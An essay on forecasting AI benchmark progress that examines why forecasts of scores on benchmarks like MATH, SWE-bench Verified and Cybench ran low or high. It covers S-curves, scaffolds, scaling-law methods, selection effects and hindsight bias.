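Suppose the best score on a benchmark starts at about 2% (2.4% before rounding) and gains 1.5 log-odds units a year, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 4.5. A forecaster expects each year's gain in percentage points to equal the last one:

| Year | Score | Forecast | Signed error (points) |
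|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | – |
| 2 | 10% | – | – |
| 3 | 33% | 18% | +15 |
| 4 | 69% | 56% | +13 |
| 5 | 91% | 105% | −14 |
| 6 | 98% | 113% | −15 |

The forecasts are too low while the yearly gains are growing and too high once they shrink. The last two also exceed the maximum possible score, a mistake real forecasters sometimes make. The highest possible score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, but Epoch AI found that some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted more than that, probably because they hadn't considered the limit.

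Real scores move roughly as in the example. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, fitted a curve to 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and estimated that the odds of solving a problem multiplied by about 5.8 each year, an increase of 1.76 log-odds units. On MATH, the rise from 6.9% in March 2021 to 69.6% in June 2023 averaged about 1.5 units a year, though most of it came in one jump.

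The famous miss on MATH came from underestimating the speed of progress, not from misjudging the shape of the curve. The 2021 forecasters expected yearly gains to grow, as they do on the lower half of an S-curve, but their forecast rose only about 0.7 log-odds units a year, half the actual rate.

Respondents to the 2025 survey also misjudged how fast scores would rise more than the shape of the curve. Their median forecasts implied too large a gain on SWE-bench Verified (1.8 units, against an actual 1.2) and too small a gain on Cybench (1.1, against 2.1) and OSWorld (1.5, against 2.1).

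Speed is hard to judge because every benchmark has its own curve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a score. On a steep benchmark, a small improvement in the models is enough to take scores from low to high. Epoch AI notes that scores near 0% reveal little about which model is better, so a forecaster looking at a 2% score can't easily tell how far away the steep part is.

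Forecasts made with formulas can have the same bias as those made by people. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Score forecasts based on those estimates would tend to be too low.

### What makes forecasts too low

Forecasters often start from an outdated figure, as they did on Cybench. The survey's revenue question shows roughly how much this matters. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent's forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the later figure gives about $22 billion, which would have closed 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating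 growth.

Forecasters also err by extending a long-run trend after progress has sped up, as Cotra did with METR's time horizon in January 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among other models.

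The change was hard to see at the time. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of their threshold for an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They found that a trend line drawn in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

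Forecasters can also allow too little for methods they haven't thought of. Some respondents gave low forecasts for OSWorld because they thought models would have to get much better at interpreting images of the screen. Epoch AI points out that a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface.

Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH shows that an incomplete list of expected improvements doesn't always make a forecast too low. He forgot that later models would train on more data overall, which raised the score. But he also forgot that the next record-holder might train on less mathematics than Minerva. The new record-holder used only 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematical material, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. His median was slightly too high, although most of the improvements on his list did happen.

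Whether forecasters underestimate growth in computing power is less clear. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 report by Cotra whose central estimate put human-level AI in the 2050s. The report's assumptions implied that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

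About three-quarters of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from efficiency rather than the amount of computing. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, but they became about three times as efficient. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament even overestimated computing hardware, so low benchmark forecasts more likely came from misjudging efficiency than from misjudging hardware.

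Efficiency is hard to measure even in retrospect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no improvement to fiftyfold across model families.

Once a benchmark becomes prominent, AI companies also train their models to do well on it. Kaliaperumal notes that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, openly trained its Kimi K3 model for agent benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a separate puzzle test, it only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests some of its gain was specific to the better-known test.

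Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar difference. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that give models five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. The comparison is only suggestive, because WeirdML had just one year of data from before reasoning models.

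If this is right, someone could judge AI's general progress correctly and still underpredict scores on the most popular benchmarks. But forecasters can allow for this effect, as some did for SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high.

### What makes forecasts too high

Faulty tasks can lower the top of the curve. If 10% of the tasks in the worked example were impossible, every score would be a tenth lower. The second-year score would fall by only 1 point, from 10% to 9%, but the fifth-year score would fall from 91% to 82%. A forecaster would hardly notice the problem until scores were high.

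The limit is rarely so clear in practice. For example, later models passed many of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The limit is also hard to estimate from the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* fitted curves to the best results on several benchmarks and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

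Scores also stay low when nobody tries hard to raise them, for example by improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The paper's central forecast for reaching 90% was around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and January 2028 with the simple one.

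A result also counts as a failure if nobody reports it in the required form, as on some early Metaculus questions. Few organisations produce the results that forecasters rely on. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 71 published measurements of AI progress, mostly benchmark results, and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR time horizon.

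When no one is trying to improve the score on a benchmark, the official record can fall behind what models can do, making forecasts of steady progress look too high. If a well-funded team later makes an attempt, the score can jump, making the same forecasts look too low. This is roughly what happened on MATH in June 2022.

A jump can then lead forecasters to expect too much. In May 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by December and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most of both would score close to 75%. The best score turned out to be 40.7%. The researcher later concluded that the forecast had given too much weight to o3's jump the previous December. The difficulty levels were also a poor guide to what AI could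 solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

### Does a formula do better?

Over all the XPT's resolved questions, the median forecast did no better than simply extending the current trend, so it is reasonable to ask whether a formula would also remove the bias on AI benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues compared six statistical methods. The one they used for their main forecasts has two steps:

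1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
2. Fit an S-curve that relates those ratings to benchmark scores, and use it to convert the predicted rating into a score.

In tests on past data, this method had a typical error (root mean square) of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of the test periods were only two months long. The 2025 survey's median forecasts, made about a year ahead, had a typical error of about 12 points on the four benchmarks scored as percentages, so people did not do obviously worse, although the benchmarks were different.

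The team published its forecasts for January 2026 in February 2025, shortly after the survey closed. Three of the benchmarks overlap:

| Benchmark | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula missed in the same direction as the survey on all three benchmarks. It was slightly closer on the first two and much further off on RE-Bench. Three results are too few to tell which approach is better, but they suggest that human caution isn't the only cause of low forecasts.

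Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecasts could be too low. Nearly all the models in their data came from before the shift to reasoning models, and METR had made little effort to get the best possible RE-Bench scores. The survey's respondents could allow for both problems, and apparently did so when forecasting RE-Bench.

Formulas do much better when the training method stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training (2025)* predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the original data, with an average error of less than 3 points. But the researchers fitted their formula without results within 5 points of random guessing, which excluded the flat start of the curve, where forecasting is hardest.

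If small models fail every task, their scores can't show how close they are to succeeding. *Hinted Scaling Laws (2026)* addresses this by testing models with eleven levels of hints, fitting a single formula to the results, and using it to predict how larger models would score with no hints. Laboratories can do this with their own models before training a bigger one. Outsiders usually can't predict scores from computing power, because companies no longer disclose it. Costa found no estimates of training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including all the 2026 models in the audit.

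Formulas based on computing power can also become out of date in one subject while still working in others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities (2026)* used thousands of model versions to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of computing power, then checked these limits against later models. The limits held up well on four of six tasks, but in mathematics they kept rising. A forecast based on the earlier limits would have been too low in mathematics even if it got computing power exactly right. Human forecasters also made some of their largest errors in mathematics.

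A forecast also depends on which curve the forecaster chooses. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height when its growth begins to slow. The longest horizon at that time was below 5 hours, so the fit implied a maximum of less than 10 hours. By November 2026, the best models had time horizons of about a work week.

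Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the existing data couldn't rule out a slowdown. They weren't trying to make a forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Their curve fitted the past well, which shows how little we can learn about the next year from a good fit.

A better check is to fit curves to early results and measure how well they predict later ones, as Epoch AI did with eight kinds of curve. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best on three of four measures, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used this method, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

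The most successful simple forecast so far combines many benchmarks. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 13 ECI points. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate gives 161 by June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on that date, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast was too low by about six weeks of progress. Combining many benchmarks helps because a jump on one has little effect on the overall score, but forecasters still can't use that score to predict which benchmark will jump.

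In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected faster progress than the trend implied. Their median forecast for the end of the year was about 174, while the same straight line reaches only about 168. On November 4, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, which may make the comparison difficult to score.

Changes like this can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Someone who correctly predicted three doublings (an eightfold increase) on the old test would see about a twelvefold increase on the new one and seem to have underpredicted progress. Because the comparison covers only seven models, the true difference could be much smaller.

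## How much of the pattern comes from selection and hindsight?

An unbiased forecaster can have a record that looks biased simply because someone checks it too soon. Suppose the forecaster predicts when AI will reach each of 100 milestones, and gives every milestone a 25% chance of falling within two years, a 50% chance within five and a 75% chance within twelve. Suppose too that these probabilities are exactly right. The record would typically look like this:

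| Time of check | Milestones reached | Before the median date | After the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 years | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 years | 75 | 50 | 25 |

In a hypothetical set of perfectly calibrated forecasts, AI reaches 25 milestones within two years, all at least three years before their median dates. Anyone who looks only at the milestones reached so far will see 25 underpredictions and no overpredictions. Even after 12 years, two-thirds of the milestones reached will have come early.

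A scorer can correct for this by comparing the number of milestones reached with the number the forecasts implied. After two years, both are 25. If AI had reached 40, that would be evidence of underprediction, because if the milestones were independent, that many would be reached by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The scorer could also wait until the median date has passed and count every milestone AI hasn't reached as late. After five years, that gives 50 early and 50 late. On the Metaculus date questions from 2021, six of seven arrivals were early, but after this kind of correction the record ran slightly late.

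The XPT has one result of this kind. Its Mathematical Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the Forecasting Research Institute's AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Early resolution therefore explains very little of the XPT's findings.

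Early resolution could distort the next round of XPT results more. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he affirmed it tomorrow, the superforecasters' forecast would immediately count as another miss, but if he never does, it won't count as a success until 2030.

### A best score can't go down

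Benchmark questions with a fixed date have a milder version of the same problem. The best score so far on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast of December's best score can prove too low as early as January, but nobody can be sure it was too high until December 31.

Suppose forecasters make unbiased predictions for 20 benchmarks. By the end of June, the best scores on six have passed the median forecasts. An article written that week could report six underpredictions and no overpredictions, although the final count will probably be close to ten of each. Several forecasts for 2026 became known as misses this way, months before their deadlines.

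In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra checks forecasts she made in January. She had listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI would complete five of the ten on average. By mid-August, about 60% of the way through the period, AI had clearly completed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Olympiad. It had arguably completed two more, making a simple visual novel and producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, though some readers doubted that an AI could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper. None of the other six could yet count as a failure.

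If AI's chance of completing a given task were the same on every day of the period, Cotra's probabilities would imply about 3.7 successes by then, close to the actual count of two to four. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show this, but she may be right, because she also considered how close the unfinished tasks seemed and how far ahead mathematics was.

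### One advance, several misses

The sign test's 1-in-16 chance for four outcomes out of four assumes independent questions. If one new model raised several of the scores, the four outcomes may be worth only one or two observations:

| Four outcomes treated as | Chance that all are above the median |
|---|---|
| Four independent questions | 1 in 16 |
| Two independent questions | 1 in 4 |
| One question | 1 in 2 |

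The truth will usually be somewhere between these cases. Suppose each forecast error is the sum of a shared part, which depends on how fast AI improved overall, and a separate part for that benchmark. If all the parts are independent and come from the same distribution, centred symmetrically on zero, then

chance that all *n* outcomes are above their medians = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

This is because the errors are all positive only when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all *n* separate parts. The reversed shared part and the separate parts are *n* + 1 draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest.

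For four questions, the chance is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 16. For ten, it is 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 1,024, so adding more benchmarks from the same year barely strengthens the case. Forecasts from a different year would strengthen it much more.

Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey were quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. But the forecast errors needn't be correlated too, since forecasters can expect the scores to rise together. The median forecast in that survey was too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, so something other than the general pace of AI must have caused much of the error.

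Shared causes weaken both the evidence of bias from a run of underpredictions and the evidence of accuracy from a year of close forecasts. The forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but they too may count as only one or two independent observations.

### Which benchmarks people ask about

Benchmark designers sometimes keep only the questions that existing models get wrong, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Some of those wrong answers will have been bad luck, so the starting score is too low.

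A model that has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt will get about 700 wrong the first time. If a benchmark's designers keep only those 700, the model's score on the new benchmark is 0% by construction, but it will score about 30% if it takes the test again, without having improved. Real models answer more consistently, so the actual effect is smaller, but forecasters who take the first published score at face value will still tend to predict scores that are too low.

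That is a real forecasting error, since forecasters can allow for it. Choosing benchmarks before anyone knows the results limits what we can conclude from those results, but it can't make an unbiased forecast look biased. Cotra points out that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Quick progress on them would therefore be weaker evidence of progress on work that is hard to specify, but it would still count against her forecasts for those tasks.

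Choosing benchmarks after the results are known is more misleading. People tend to write about benchmarks that models have saturated, and often stop checking those where scores have stalled. Nobody kept scoring the 2021 forecasts for adversarial CIFAR-10, or the 2016 forecast for Angry Birds. Someone who looks up old forecasts only for saturated benchmarks will mostly find cases where scores rose a lot, which are the cases where a forecast was most likely to be too low.

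Benchmarks don't always become famous because scores rose faster than expected. The first version of ARC-AGI became famous because scores on it stayed low for years, and SWE-bench Verified is one of the best-known benchmarks even though forecasters predicted higher scores than models achieved. Focusing on famous benchmarks probably still biases the sample toward underpredictions, but it's hard to know by how much.

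### Which misses people retell

Selective retelling can make unbiased forecasts look systematically too low. Suppose 40 such forecasts split evenly between underpredictions and overpredictions, and writers mention 12 of the underpredictions but only three of the overpredictions. Of the 15 forecasts that readers see, 80% were too low. In general, the odds that a retold forecast is an underprediction equal the odds among all forecasts multiplied by how many times more likely writers are to mention an underprediction than an overprediction, which is four in this example.

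Several retellings leave out cases that would weaken them:

| What people retell | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 2021 contest: forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far too low | The forecast for video recognition was nearly right, and the one for adversarial CIFAR-10 was too high |
| XPT: forecasters underpredicted all four AI results | The same people expected too much from green technology |
| 2022 survey: nine milestones came early and none late | No median date had passed, so none could be late |
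| 18 promises about driverless cars all failed | A taxi service much like the one Brooks ruled out before 2032 was running by January 2025 |
| AI made experienced programmers 19% slower | METR's later trial suggested that newer tools made them faster |

The last two rows concern retellings by sceptics. Citing only robots and cars that missed their predicted dates is as selective as citing only MATH.

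Vox's headline was about forecasts of AI progress, so it was fair to leave out the price of hydrogen. The article is also more balanced than its headline, at least at the start, though a reader who remembers only "They were all wrong" will forget this. It opens with two well-informed people who had changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, had come to expect human-level AI sooner, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had become more doubtful that models would soon learn on the job as people do.

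Adding back the missing cases changes the share of forecasts that were too low more than it changes the size of the worst errors. In the 2021 contest, that share drops from two out of two to three out of four, but the MATH forecast is still 37.6 points too low.

### What hindsight does to memory

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made the bias a subject of research.

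About 370 students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Others were also told how the event had ended, but the researchers gave different students different endings, so most of these students were told a false one. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

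Fischhoff next asked 80 students to ignore the ending and answer as if they had never read it. The effect hardly shrank, with an average difference of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Anyone who judges an old AI forecast today is in a similar position, because they have to imagine how the future looked to someone who didn't know the score.

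Another study tested memory of real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. Events they had originally called very unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely had happened, so few outcomes looked surprising in hindsight.

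### How strong is the effect?

Later reviews found a fairly small effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 equals a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

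FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) studied 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main test, though combining all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies also looked at symptoms of depression and describe their results in almost the same words. Taken with the two large reviews, the replications suggest that the bias is real but its size depends a lot on the task.

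Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings make no discernible difference. Helping people reconstruct what they thought at the time might work better.

### Hindsight and AI forecasts

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three errors. People may misremember what they predicted, think the outcome was more likely than it was, or overrate their own ability to predict. On MATH, for example, someone might remember expecting a much higher score than they actually expected, decide that a large jump was bound to happen once Google trained a model on mathematics, or feel sure that they would have predicted it.

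All of these mistakes make a person's own unwritten forecasts seem better than they were, and make other people's written forecasts look foolish because those don't improve in memory. Someone can therefore forget that progress on MATH surprised them too, and wonder how the paid forecasters could have been so wrong.

Hindsight bias is probably not strong enough to make good forecasts look terrible. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If people react to AI news in the same way, they would think the 9.3% chance that superforecasters gave to the MATH result should have been about 17%. Even the strongest effect in that experiment, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would only raise it to 26%. However, the experiment tested students reading about a colonial war, which may be a poor guide to how people judge AI forecasts.

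Hindsight bias can't easily explain why many people remember being surprised by AI, because it should make them remember fewer surprises. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls underestimating benchmark progress before she registered forecasts. Hindsight would tend to erase such a memory, so it may well be accurate. But she may also recall the surprises more easily than the benchmarks that went roughly as she expected.

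Even a written forecast doesn't preserve the reasoning behind it. Cotra forecast about $17 billion for AI companies' 2025 revenue, measured as December's revenue multiplied by 12. The result was about $30.5 billion. About a year after making the forecast, she first thought she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference. Without her written forecast and the survey's starting figure, she would probably have kept the wrong explanation.

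### Which misses remain?

Hindsight and selective retelling can't change a forecast that someone wrote down in advance. Early resolution can't distort a question with a fixed date once that date has passed. Three sets of benchmark forecasts come closest to escaping all of these problems, because someone fixed the questions and deadlines beforehand and reported the unremarkable results too:

| Set | Outcomes above the median forecast | Largest underprediction |
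|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest, results for June 2022 | 3 of 4 | MATH, by 37.6 points |
| XPT superforecasters, three fixed-date benchmarks | 3 of 3 | MMLU, at about the 93rd percentile |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 4 of 5 | Cybench, by 20 points |

Ten of the 12 outcomes were above the median forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, ten or more would be above it about 2% of the time. But the questions are not independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in two of the sets and a few strong models account for many of the scores. If each set counts as one observation, all three have outcomes mostly above the median, which would happen by chance 1 time in 8. The direction of the errors is therefore at most weak evidence of underprediction.

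The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. The 2022 results for MATH and MMLU were above the contest forecasters' 90% ranges, and even the MATH forecast for 2025 was far too low. Neither selection nor hindsight produced those errors. The errors in the 2025 survey were smaller, and two of the four outcomes above the median forecast were barely above it. After the corrections, the remaining pattern is mostly a large underprediction of language model progress between 2021 and 2024, followed by a much weaker tendency to underpredict in 2025.

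The low benchmark forecasts in Open Philanthropy's AI Progress Tournament add some support for systematic underprediction, but Prieto found them by dividing the questions into four kinds. Even if forecasters were unbiased on all four, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one kind would look biased at the usual 5% threshold. The XPT's benchmark forecasts were also too low, which makes the result more believable, but the two tournaments cover overlapping years and may reflect the same advances.

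The 2022 survey of AI researchers is weaker evidence of underprediction. Excluding three milestones that AI had reached before the survey began, AI had reached six of the remaining 29 by mid-2023. If each had a 10% chance, we would expect about three. ChatGPT accounted for five of the six, so they amount to one very large surprise and perhaps one other.

The misses known so far for 2026 are not a complete set, because the questions on which AI is falling short are still open. AI Digest's 2026 survey should provide a complete set in January. If its benchmark results also lean toward underprediction, all four sets will lean that way, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16 even if the sets were independent.
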